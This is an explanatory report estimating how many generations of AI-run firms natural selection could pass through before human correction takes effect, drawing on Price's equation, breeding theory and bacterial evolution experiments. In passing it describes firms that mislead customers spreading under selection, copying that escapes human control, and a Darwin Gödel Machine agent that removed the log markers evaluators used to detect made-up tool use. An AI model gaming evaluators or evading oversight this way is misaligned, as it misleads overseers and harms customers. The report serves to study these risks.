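# How many generations of AI-run firms could pass before people can intervene

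## What counts as a generation of firms, and what the count is for

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, make the day-to-day decisions, including management decisions. Because such a firm consists largely of software, its owner could in principle open it in the morning and close it by the evening. Natural selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers survive and multiply become more common in a population over generations. Economists have used this idea to explain which companies survive in a market. If AI-run firms can open and close within hours, could selection change their traits before people notice and correct the change?

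In this report, "before human oversight matters" means before a human correction takes effect, however early somebody raised the alarm. Suppose an auditor discovers on Monday that a popular template for AI-run firms produces firms that cheat their customers, but the copying doesn't stop until Friday. Selection continues until Friday, so any generations that pass between Monday and Friday are included in the count.

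Calendar time is a poor measure of how far selection can get before people can intervene. The formulas for how long selection takes measure time in generations, and in one year bacteria can go through thousands of generations while cattle go through less than one. Counting generations would also help in a dispute that has so far relied mostly on intuition. In 2026 the philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that warnings of uncontrolled AI evolution overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that nobody should speak confidently about the timescale, and that the stakes called for regulation anyway. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for something regulators could measure. The number of generations between two human reviews is one candidate.

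### Variation, inheritance and selection

Selection needs units that differ from one another, offspring that resemble their parents, and a link between the differences and the number of offspring. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included all three in a small experiment. Twenty agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, each agent answered one arithmetic problem for pay, and its balance rose or fell under the rules of the market. Agents with a balance below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace each one, the experimenters drew a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, had a language model rewrite the parent's prompt with some variation, and started a new agent with the new prompt.

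One such cycle of testing, closing and copying is a *selection round*. The experiment also had a control in which two agents left at random each round and any survivor, profitable or not, could supply the next prompt. Turnover in the control was at least as fast as in the two markets, and prompts still passed from parent to offspring, so a population can go through many generations without any selection. The number of generations measures how many opportunities there were for selection, but not how strong it was.

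The arithmetic that joins them is Price's equation, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used to ask whether companies evolve at all. In its simplest form it reads

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{cov}(w, z)$$

where *z* is some trait, *w* is a unit's number of offspring relative to the average, and the left side is the change in the average trait over one generation. Say half of all firms cut corners on safety, and those firms leave 1.1 copies each while the careful ones leave 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of corner-cutters rises from 50% to 55% in one generation. That assumes perfect copying. If offspring keep only half of what sets their parents apart from the average, the share reaches 52.5%.

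A person may well choose which firms get copied. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeding", in which people decide which AI systems to copy, from an "ecosystem", in which copying has escaped their control. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by outward behavior and can miss rare catastrophic failures. Similarly, an owner who copies the most profitable firm template every month is part of the selection round, but is a check on it only if he or she looks at something besides profit.

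### Founding, copying and closing

Figures on business turnover tend to combine events that matter differently for selection. When founders design a company from scratch, they add a member to the population but don't continue a lineage. A new firm continues a lineage only if it copies instructions, structure or methods from an existing firm that did well.

Firm closures alone can change a population, up to a point. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that AI-run corporations that hand control to agents with conflicting goals will run out of assets, lose the ability to buy computing power, and die. The survivors will on average be better organized. Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of selection with stars. A star that explodes soon after forming is less likely to be there when somebody looks up, so the visible stars are a selected sample. But a long-lived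 star does not pass its longevity on to new stars, and nobody expects to find intricate machinery inside stars for making them burn longer. He calls this a "once-off winnowing". *Cumulative adaptation* is change that builds up over many rounds, each starting from the results of the last, and it requires that the survivors serve as patterns for the newcomers.

### How to count

*Generation time* is the average age of a parent unit when its offspring are founded. It can be much shorter than the parent's lifetime. A firm that operates for twenty years but serves as a template for new firms at one, two and six months old has a generation time of three months.

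In a whole population, with firms of all ages opening and closing at once, a different measure is easier to work with. Yudkowsky remarked that "generations" is less an integer than an integral over the newly created fraction of the population. Written out, the number of *effective generations* in a period of length *T* is

$$G = \int_0^T b(t)\,dt$$

where *b* is the rate of founding per existing unit. If 10% of firms are new each year, five years hold half a generation. When a population of constant size has founded as many new firms as it contains, it has passed through one effective generation, though not every original firm need have gone. If closings strike at random, about 37% of the originals are still open at that point.

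The integral includes every founding, so it gives an upper limit on the number of generations that count for inheritance. The five years in the example contain half an effective generation. If only one new firm in five copies a successful parent, that amounts to a tenth of a generation of copying.

Rounds are also easy to confuse with generations. Pilgrim and colleagues ran their markets for 25 rounds, which replaced the population only about one to two and a half times. In the market that fined wrong answers, an average of 0.74 of the 20 agents went bankrupt per round, which makes about 0.9 effective generations in the whole run. In the market that charged for the length of answers, the average was 1.99, or about 2.5 generations.

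When a population is growing, the number of generations also depends on how they are counted. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment that began in 1988, as *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* describes it, researchers dilute each culture a hundredfold every day and let it grow back. That takes log₂ 100, or 6.64, doublings, which the experiment reports as generations. For the same growth, the integral gives the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6, because each doubling adds only 0.69 when the population in the denominator is growing. Either count is valid, but mixing them is an error. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, found that researchers in the field persistently made a version of this error. They divided a mutant's growth rate by that of the original strain, which overstates the strength of selection per cell division by a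 factor of 1/ln 2, about 1.44. Anyone comparing firms with microbes therefore has to convert their generations to the same measure first.

The same logarithm limits how many generations expansion alone can produce. If one AI-run firm multiplies into a million and none closes, that is 20 doublings, or 13.8 effective generations. The count then stops unless firms keep closing and make room for new ones. Yudkowsky made this point about self-copying nanomachines, which would run out of matter after a small number of generations. Firms would be limited by customers and computing power.

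All of these figures depend on the unit used. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an individual as a fixed quantity of computing power running one copy of a model, and a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. That gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. By their definition, a thousand successive firms that all ran on one model during a single spring would belong to one generation. They warn in a footnote that the definition of a generation also changes one of their results, a ceiling on how much human-helping behavior selection can sustain when people reward it only by restoring AI systems after failures.

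For AI-run firms, the natural unit is whatever owners start, copy or close as a whole. This could be a firm, a division, or a team of agents with its instructions. Instructions can change many times while the underlying model stays the same, and in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, only the instructions varied.

### What complex adaptation requires

Yudkowsky's essay ends with a list of conditions. Where all of them hold, he argues, selection can produce complex adaptations, meaning traits with many parts that work only together:

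- units that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between characteristics and reproduction
- inheritance that stays faithful over many generations
- frequent births, amounting to a significant fraction of the breeding population
- all of this continuing through many iterations

Ordinary companies vary, and incompetent ones go bankrupt, but companies pass on their traits poorly. Much of a company's character comes from a few key people, who cannot be copied into a new company. If each new company keeps half of its parent's distinctiveness, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so the effects of any earlier selection are mostly lost. DNA, by contrast, picks up about one error per hundred million bases per generation.

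He then argues that perfect copying would not have helped companies much. Even with digital fidelity, corporations would be "at most ten generations into the RNA World", the hypothetical early stage of life when RNA molecules copied themselves and DNA did not yet exist. By comparison, he says a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. The essay doesn't show a calculation for the ten, so it is best read as a rough judgment about how long corporations have existed and how slowly they produce new ones. That judgment is about human firms and would not hold for firms with faster turnover, which is why the pace of AI-run firms is worth estimating.

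His bar is also high. A reader replied under the essay that selection can have large practical effects without building anything new. The reader's example was a population of self-copying robots with a circuit that shuts off replication. One robot with a broken circuit is enough to start runaway replication in a single step of selection. Similarly, a trait that some firms already have, such as a willingness to mislead customers, would spread because it is profitable. Ten generations could be plenty for that but far too few to evolve an elaborate new scheme of deception.

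However, elaborate schemes can also come from deliberate design. Yudkowsky notes that people in companies supply intelligently designed "mutations" that would take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, while bankruptcy adds only a handful. This is *guided variation*, and AI agents, like people, may supply it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats the inheritance of improvements acquired during a lifetime, and agents' control over their own search for improvements, as mechanisms that alter the speed of adaptation. The number of generations therefore limits what selection can do, but not how fast firms can change by design.

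### Why companies do not clone themselves

The essayist Gwern Branwen discusses the lack of inheritance among firms in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Some companies are persistently far more efficient than others in the same trade. He asks why the exceptional ones don't clone themselves and take over every market, and why today's businesses aren't all descended from one superb company of fifty years ago, with the rest bankrupt or bought up.

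He answers that corporations have variation and selection but lack replication, because they consist of people and there is no "corporate DNA" to copy. A division spun off from a large company may be nothing like its parent and lack whatever made the parent good, while a business the company acquires keeps its own character. A company may even fail to replicate itself over time, as staff leave and habits decay. He contrasts this with software such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which anyone who has its files can copy indefinitely, with every copy playing as well as the original.

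This argument rests on something that has not happened, and other obstacles, such as regulation, local knowledge and rivals' hold on their customers, could partly explain why it hasn't. Good practices can also spread without new firms. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that companies copy one another's successful ideas. Another replied that very few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of advocacy. If that is typical, imitation also spreads good practices unreliably, and Branwen's explanation still mostly holds.

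A firm made of software might not share this handicap. Dwarkesh Patel bases a forecast on that difference in *What fully automated firms will look like*, and a basic version of the software needed already exists in Paperclip, a program for running companies staffed by AI agents. According to Paperclip's *Export & Import*, a user can save a company as a folder of readable text files containing its goal, its reporting lines, and each agent's role, instructions and skills, then load the folder as a new company under another name. The guide suggests this as a way to start a similar business. Paperclip's *Company Commands* lists separate commands for founding, copying and closing a company, and a script can run the copying. Closing a company permanently is harder because deletion has to pass four checks, and the manual recommends archiving instead, which can be reversed.

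The copies are less complete than a bacterium's. By default the export covers only the company's basic details and its agents, and users must ask for projects, tasks and skills. The package never includes passwords or access keys. It also leaves out customers, contracts, reputation and money, which for many businesses are most of what made the parent succeed. Some agents may run on a different underlying model, because the program uses a Claude-based default where the package does not specify how an agent should run.

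Selection cannot act on a population of identical firms. For this reason, Yudkowsky endorsed a proposal to encrypt the instructions of nanomachines so that any copying error would scramble them completely. Text files also copy without error, but anybody, including an AI agent, can edit a line before making the next copy. A population of firms copied as text files could therefore combine faithful inheritance with as much variation as its owners or agents chose to introduce.

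In Paperclip, imported agents start with their scheduled activity switched off, so that a person can check the configuration and set a budget before the agents begin to spend. The user decides how long this pause lasts and how carefully to check.

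## How many generations selection needs, according to theory

A trait that gives firms 3% more offspring needs several hundred generations to spread from one firm to all of a large population. With 50% more offspring, it needs a few dozen. Both numbers come from a formula that assumes copies are faithful and the advantage stays constant. Fast turnover achieves much less when copying is careless or testing is hasty.

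### The full Price equation

The simple form of Price's equation used earlier leaves out any difference between parents and their offspring. The full equation adds a second term for it:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is a unit's number of offspring relative to the average, Δ*z* is the difference in that trait between a unit and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The average trait changes when units with more of the trait leave more offspring, or when offspring differ from their parents. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls these two parts selection and transmission.

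In the earlier population, half of all firms cut corners on safety and leave 1.1 copies each, while the careful firms leave 0.9. Selection adds 5 percentage points to the share of corner-cutters. If somebody checks the templates during copying and repairs one in ten of the bad ones, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.1), or −5.5 points. The share then falls from 50% to 49.5%, so in this case a fairly modest repair rate is enough to offset selection.

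The second term can also speed up change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this term covers every force that the selection term leaves out. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that the features of human culture that look designed may owe more to biases in transmission than to selection. An AI agent that improves a firm's instructions before copying them would also act through the second term, as a form of guided variation.

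Selection can also act inside firms. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) splits the equation for companies that employ both people and AI agents. It has one term for selection between groups such as firms, separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI agents within each group, and further terms for the interaction of the two. A firm that keeps copying its most successful agents could therefore change a great deal even if no firm opens or closes. Counting only generations of firms would miss this change, so the count would have to include generations of agents as well.

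Price's equation is true by definition and does not predict anything by itself. Frank notes that, in its abstract form, the equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection. A forecast also needs an assumption about how large the selective advantage is and whether it lasts.

### How long a rare trait takes to spread

The simplest assumption is that units with the trait always leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as units without it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by the factor 1 + *s* in every generation. In a population of *N* units, a new trait starts with one carrier to *N* − 1 non-carriers. When only one non-carrier is left, the ratio is *N* − 1 to one. It has grown by a factor of about *N*², so the number of generations *t* satisfies (1 + *s*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *N*², which gives

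$$t = \frac{2\ln N}{\ln(1+s)} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s} \quad \text{for small } s$$

Yudkowsky used the approximation on the right in his essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. For a 3% advantage among 100,000 units, it gives 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or 768 generations, while the exact formula gives 779. A population five times as large needs 875, only 14% more, because the approximation uses the logarithm of population size. The size of the advantage matters far more. For a 1% advantage in a population of a million, the essay gives 2,763 generations, so Boudry's claim that selection needs thousands of generations would fit advantages of about that size.

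For large advantages the approximation is too low. The table compares the two formulas for 10,000 units.

| Advantage (*s*) | Approximation, 2 ln *N* / *s* | Exact, 2 ln *N* / ln(1 + *s*) | Generations until half have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,842 | 1,851 | 926 |
| 3% | 614 | 623 | 312 |
| 10% | 184 | 193 | 97 |
| 50% | 37 | 45 | 23 |
| 100% | 18 | 27 | 13 |
| 900% | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The last column matters for oversight because a harmful trait can do damage before it reaches every firm. It also shows that a trait is rare for half of the time it takes to spread. With a 50% advantage, a trait that one firm in ten already has reaches half of the population in 5.4 generations, compared with 23 for a trait that starts in a single firm.

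The formula assumes that the whole population of firms is replaced at once each generation, whereas real firms open and close at different times. Suppose the trait raises the rate at which firms found copies by the proportion *s*, and all firms are equally likely to close. The trait then takes over in 2 ln *N* / *s* + ln *N* effective generations. For a 50% advantage among 10,000 firms, this gives 46 effective generations, compared with 45 generations under the original formula, so the table can be used for effective generations too.

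All of this assumes that the trait starts to spread, but a lone carrier can easily fail for unrelated reasons. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* puts the chance of spreading at about twice the trait's advantage (2*s*), or 6% for a 3% advantage. If the gene dies out, the same mutation may not occur again for a hundred generations. The rule breaks down for large advantages, since a 50% advantage would make success certain. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways* supplied a fuller formula, which gives 63% for that case. Even in very large populations, the time a successful trait needs to take over can vary substantially around its average, according to *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*.

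An owner of AI-run firms can avoid most of this bad luck by starting a new template a hundred times. If each start has a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%.

Owners can also make the advantage itself much larger than any gene's. Yudkowsky compares a spreading gene to a Henry Ford who has to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, and repeat this until he reaches a million. In a market, by contrast, investors who notice a 20% return supply capital, and rivals imitate the business. An owner who founds ten copies of a successful firm for every copy of an ordinary one creates the 900% advantage in the table's last row. For AI-run firms, *s* therefore depends largely on how owners and investors respond to results.

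But a large advantage may not last. Misleading customers, for example, might be very profitable while few firms do it, but much less so once customers grow suspicious. The takeover would then slow or stop partway, so the formula gives the time needed only if the advantage holds.

### Why imperfect copying sets a limit

A trait that is either present or absent can spread as long as copying preserves it. But many qualities of a firm are matters of degree, and each round of copying can lose part of them.

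Let *S* be the gain from one round of selection, meaning how far the chosen parents exceed the current average. Let *h* be the copying fidelity, the fraction of the parents' lead that their offspring keep, and measure the lead from a fixed starting level. After one round the population is ahead by *hS*. In the next round the parents are ahead by *hS* + *S*, and their offspring by *h*(*hS* + *S*). After *n* rounds the lead is

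$$x_n = \frac{hS\,(1 - h^n)}{1-h}$$

Since *h<sup>n</sup>* shrinks toward zero, the lead levels off at *hS*/(1 − *h*). At that point, copying loses as much in each round as selection gains, so the two terms in Price's equation cancel.

| Copying fidelity (*h*) | Highest possible lead | 1/(1 − *h*) rounds | Share of the limit reached by then | Rounds to reach 95% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
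| 0.5 | 1 × *S* | 2 | 75% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 × *S* | 4 | 68% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 99 × *S* | 100 | 63% | 299 |

With *h* = 0.5, a thousand rounds of selection achieve hardly more than five do, and have the same total effect as one round with perfect copying. This arithmetic implies Yudkowsky's point that ordinary companies quickly lose the effects of earlier selection.

The limit depends on what offspring revert to when copying is imperfect. The formula assumes that they fall back toward a fixed level. That is plausible for a human company that replaces an exceptional founder with an ordinary manager, or for an AI-run firm whose template leaves out a detail, so that the underlying model's default behavior takes over. In livestock, by contrast, offspring fall back only toward the average of their parents' generation, which earlier selection has already raised, so each round adds another *hS* and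 this limit doesn't apply. Which case fits AI-run firms better is an empirical question. The accuracy of file copying doesn't settle it, because a perfectly copied text file may still account for only part of what made the parent successful.

Researchers who model human culture find similar limits. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, the time and effort of learning from low-fidelity transmission limit how much a culture can accumulate. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations in which learning from others was already widespread needed fidelity above about 0.85 to enter cumulative cultural evolution under a wide range of conditions. When most individuals started out learning alone, the threshold was close to 1. The exact thresholds may be too high because, according to the paper, the simulations were set up to disfavor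 social learning. The paper's measure of fidelity is also not identical to *h*.

Accurate copying can also leave less time for improvement. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023) simulated learners who searched a network for distant, high-reward goals. Each generation had a fixed number of rounds to divide between following the teacher's route and exploring alone. After a single round of teaching, only 5.75% of students who had been shown the route to a goal five steps away reached it on their next try. Spending more rounds on teaching worked better for hard tasks, while spending more on exploration worked better for easy ones. Improvements were also less likely to accumulate when teachers always demonstrated the route they rated best than when they sometimes demonstrated others.

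Software firms face a milder version of this trade-off, because copying a folder takes almost no time. The finding about teachers may still apply, so an owner who copies only the current favorite may have little to choose from in later rounds.

### Why shorter rounds help only up to a point

Animal breeders have to decide how long to test an animal before breeding from it. According to Frank, they have long relied on covariance expressions like the selection term in Price's equation. Their standard formula for progress per unit of time, known as the breeder's equation, is

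$$\text{change per unit of time} = \frac{i \, r \, \sigma}{L}$$

Selection intensity, *i*, is how far the chosen parents' average test score exceeds the population's average, in standard deviations. It rises as the breeder keeps a smaller share, and equals 1.4 when the breeder keeps the best fifth. Accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between test results and true heritable quality. The heritable spread, *σ*, measures how much that quality varies in the population, and *L* is the generation time.

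If the generation time *L* falls by half and nothing else changes, the rate of progress doubles. But a shorter test is usually less accurate, so shorter generations speed up progress only if accuracy falls by a smaller proportion than *L* does.

Suppose a firm's daily profit is its true quality plus random noise, independent from day to day. Averaging over *t* days gives an accuracy of √(*t* / (*t* + *k*)), where *k* is the number of days after which noise and true differences contribute equally to the average. For very short tests, accuracy is roughly proportional to the square root of the test's length. A test a quarter as long is therefore about half as accurate, but four times as many fit in the same period, so progress per day about doubles. If noise were the only problem, shorter rounds would always make selection faster.

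When copying is imperfect, a drop in accuracy (*r*) also lowers the limit *hS*/(1 − *h*), because the gain per round is *S* = *i r σ*. The table gives an example in which an owner copies the best fifth of firms after each round and a 28-day test has an accuracy of 0.8. Gains are in standard deviations of heritable quality.

| Length of round | Accuracy | Gain per round | Lead after 28 days, perfect copying | Lead after 28 days, *h* = 0.75 | Limit, *h* = 0.75 |
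|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| 7 days | 0.55 | 0.78 | 3.11 | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| 1 day | 0.24 | 0.34 | 9.58 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

With perfect copying, daily rounds are more than eight times as fast as four-week rounds, but less than 28 times as fast. If each copy loses a quarter of the lead, weekly rounds are best over the first four weeks, but four-week rounds eventually get furthest. With daily rounds, the lead stops growing at about one standard deviation, because each round gains little and copying still loses a quarter of the lead.

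The 9.58 in the table also requires a steady supply of new variants, because selection among existing firms uses up variation and cannot go beyond the best one. The best of 10,000 randomly varying firms would be only about 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

Besides being noisy, short tests can miss problems that appear later. If customers need a month to discover that a product is defective, a one-week test cannot distinguish an honest firm from a fraudulent one, however many firms the owner tests. The fraudulent firm may even look better, since it saves on quality and pays refunds only later. One-week rounds would then favor whatever makes money within a week. A round meant to select for quality must therefore last long enough for defects to show, but the owner can select for early profit as fast as they like.

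### Adding learning and directed search

In the formulas so far, units change only through selection and copying losses. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026) compares selection alone with two faster mechanisms.

In the paper's model, every individual chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone. Action *a* succeeds in one state and *b* in the other. Individuals whose action succeeds have offspring, and the rest have none. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *a* failed, so the best strategy is to split. If *a* succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should choose it. Any other split lowers the lineage's expected growth, and the paper calls the shortfall "growth regret".

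Then the environment changes for good, and the chance that *a* succeeds rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new best strategy, and everybody else still follows the old one. The question is how many generations the population needs to remove most of the shortfall. The three mechanisms are:

- Selection alone ("Darwinian"). Behavior never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the better lineage grows.
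- Inherited learning ("Lamarckian"). In every generation the badly adapted lineage also closes 10% of the gap between its behavior and the best one, and passes the improvement on.
- Directed search ("agent-directed"). Before learning, the lineage generates one or more variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

Selection continues to operate in all three cases. The table gives the average number of generations in 200,000 simulated histories.

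| Mechanism | 10% of the shortfall left | 5% left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 125 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | 11 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Directed search, 1 variant | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Directed search, 2 variants | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Directed search, 5 variants | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Directed search, 10 variants | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

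The takeover formula explains most of the first row. With these settings, the better lineage has an advantage of about 8% per generation. Near the best strategy, the shortfall grows with the square of the gap in behavior, so reducing the shortfall to 1% means reducing the gap to about a tenth of its starting size. For selection alone to do this, the better lineage must grow from one in 10,000 to about 90% of the population. That takes 141 generations by the formula, close to the simulated 145. The better lineage is still rare for most of that time.

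Learning avoids this wait because the large lineage improves itself. If it closes 10% of the gap per generation, a tenth of the gap remains after 22 generations, as in the table. But if it closes only 1% per generation, adaptation takes 223 generations, longer than with selection alone. Slow learning improves the badly adapted lineage just enough for it to persist, which weakens the selection against it. In this example, the paper's ranking of long-run speeds holds only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation.

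Testing more variants per generation brings diminishing returns. Going from one variant to ten reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, but twenty variants reduce it only to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. Extra variants may even make the search take longer in calendar time. If testing one variant takes as long as the rest of a generation and the tests run one after another, a generation with ten variants lasts 11 time units, so 3.9 generations take about 43 units, compared with about 12 for the search with one variant. With enough computing power to test variants in parallel, the larger search is faster.

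These numbers rest on assumptions that favor learning and search. The model has no mutation, so selection alone could never produce the right behavior if nobody had it at the start. Learning and search could still reach it, but only because the model makes every step go in the right direction. The evaluator also recognizes the best variant without error. A firm looking for a better strategy would often try changes that make things worse, and might not notice for weeks. The model also treats the behavior that has to adapt as a single number, while a firm's strategy has many parts that affect one another.

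A generation in this model corresponds to a "model or agent improvement cycle", so the four to six generations in the table are not firm lifetimes. One firm could go through many cycles without opening or closing a branch, and many firms could open and close without their agents learning anything. The comparison between mechanisms still applies to firms. If agents can recognize improvements and pass them on, a population may change as much in a few cycles as it would in more than a hundred generations of selection alone.

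Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. Search and learning then approach the wrong behavior as fast as they would have approached the right one, and more variants speed this up. The evaluator's scores keep improving all the while. The paper gives a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that evaluators used to detect made-up tool use.

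In the model, selection eventually corrects the error because it depends on actual offspring, not on the evaluator's opinion, but correcting a small error takes very long. If the evaluator aims at 55% when the best split is 60%, the lineage that follows the right strategy has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half of the population. Search would settle near the wrong target within about ten generations.

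This rescue also depends on the model's definition of the right behavior as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. Among firms, that behavior might be fraud. Selection would then pull firms away from an honest target that their owners had chosen correctly, and people could not count on selection to repair their mistakes.

### Spreading an existing trait and building a new one

The reader who objected in the comments on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argued that a single round of selection can do serious harm if the dangerous variant already exists. Besides the self-copying robot with a broken shut-off circuit, the comment mentions space colonizers who use up the resources of every place they reach. Such colonizers could be very rare at the start and gain little complexity, yet still come to dominate the frontier.

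Selection works in one step in the robot case because the broken robot goes on copying when all the others stop, which makes its advantage practically unlimited. A comparable AI-run firm would ignore a cap on new branches while all its rivals obeyed it. An ordinary advantage takes more than one generation. With 50% more offspring per generation, one misleading firm among 10,000 becomes an average of 1.5 after one generation, and misleading firms need about 11 generations to reach 1% of the population. But if the owner replaces every firm with copies of the most profitable one, and that firm happens to be misleading, the trait spreads to all of them in one generation.

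Building something new out of random changes is much slower, because each round of selection adds little information. Keeping the better half of a population supplies at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Keeping only the best of 10,000 supplies at most about 13 bits. A design that takes 300 bits to specify would therefore need at least 300 rounds of keeping the better half, or 23 rounds of keeping only the best of 10,000. Real selection is noisier, so it would need more rounds.

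Selection takes longer when parts depend on one another. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average benefit of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, which may take a thousand generations, and the next part is unlikely to spread until B is common. If each part gave a 50% advantage among 10,000 firms, five such parts in sequence would take about 230 generations, plus the time until each part first appears. Firms that copy their templates whole could be somewhat faster. If B arises in a firm that already has A, every copy of that firm has both, so B can spread before A is common among the other firms.

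Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. If AI agents can do the same for a business strategy, selection only has to spread the finished design, which takes about 45 generations at a 50% advantage among 10,000 firms.

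## How fast microbes, farm animals and human culture have changed

Breeders in Illinois roughly tripled the protein content of maize in a hundred generations. In the best-known evolution experiment with bacteria, the cells became 26% better competitors over the first 2,000 generations, and one new ability took 31,000 generations to appear. The number of generations alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a population will change. A population changes far more per generation when breeders select strictly and useful variants already exist.

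### Quick improvement and rare novelty in bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began the long-running *E. coli* experiment with 12 populations from two ancestral strains that differed only in a harmless marker. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, these bacteria reproduce strictly asexually, so new mutations supply all the variation that selection acts on. After each daily dilution into fresh medium, the cells grow until they run out of glucose. They double every 3.6 hours on average.

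Barrick (2025) reported in *Return of the coli* in late November 2025 that the laboratory had just frozen the samples for generation 82,500. At the usual pace, the count would have reached about 85,000 by December 2026. Each counted generation is one doubling, and 82,500 doublings amount to about 57,000 effective generations.

The researchers measure progress by letting evolved cells compete against a reference strain in the same flask. Fitness, *w*, is the ratio of the two growth rates. If *w* is 1.26 relative to the ancestor, the evolved cells double 1.26 times while the ancestor doubles once. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the curve that best fits the first 50,000 generations, with *t* in doublings:

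$$w = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.095}$$

| Doublings | Time at the usual pace | Fitness gain over the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 months | 13% |
| 2,000 | 10 months | 26% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 46% |
| 50,000 | 21 years | 70% |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 72% |

More than a third of the fitness gained over 50,000 generations came in the first 2,000. Progress slowed partly because a useful mutation tends to help fitter cells less. Lineages with different useful mutations also compete, so many of those mutations never spread through the whole population.

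But fitness has kept rising. Lenski and his colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions to test whether fitness has a ceiling, and found that it rose by an average of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000 in the nine populations they could measure. A curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%, while the curve above, which has none, had predicted 3.9%. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist of the late 1990s might have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations.

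If AI-run firms followed a similar curve, oversight would matter most in the early generations, when the population would change much more per generation. A review interval that looked safe after years of slow change would have been too long at the start.

These gains measure success against competitors, not productivity. When the evolved bacteria grow alone, they yield fewer but larger cells than their ancestor, and *The stagnation paradox* warns against the common assumption that they must also grow faster than it does under those conditions. Firms could likewise become better at taking customers from one another without serving anybody better. Abilities that the daily routine does not test can also decline. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli* reports that the bacteria became more vulnerable to repeated freezing and thawing.

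*'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025) reports that all twelve cultures evolved in similar ways at first. The cells grew larger, and the coiling of their DNA became more finely tuned. They also began to grow as soon as they reached fresh medium, whereas their ancestor had needed about an hour.

Nobody could have predicted the experiment's most famous result this way. The medium contains citrate, which makes iron more available to the cells, but *E. coli* can normally eat citrate only under special circumstances. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, cells in one flask began to eat it. This gave them much more food, because the medium contains much more citrate than glucose, and the flask became visibly cloudier. The new citrate eaters used their food inefficiently at first because their metabolism had adapted to glucose. In August 2024, when the experiment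 reached 80,000 generations, Barrick noted that none of the other 11 populations had acquired the ability.

That is one success in about 900,000 generations, summed over all 12 populations. A single event can't establish a reliable rate, but it illustrates how little can be learned about novelty from a smooth fitness curve. The wait also depends on how many populations are evolving separately. If a thousand isolated populations each had the same chance per generation, the first success would come after about 900 generations on average.

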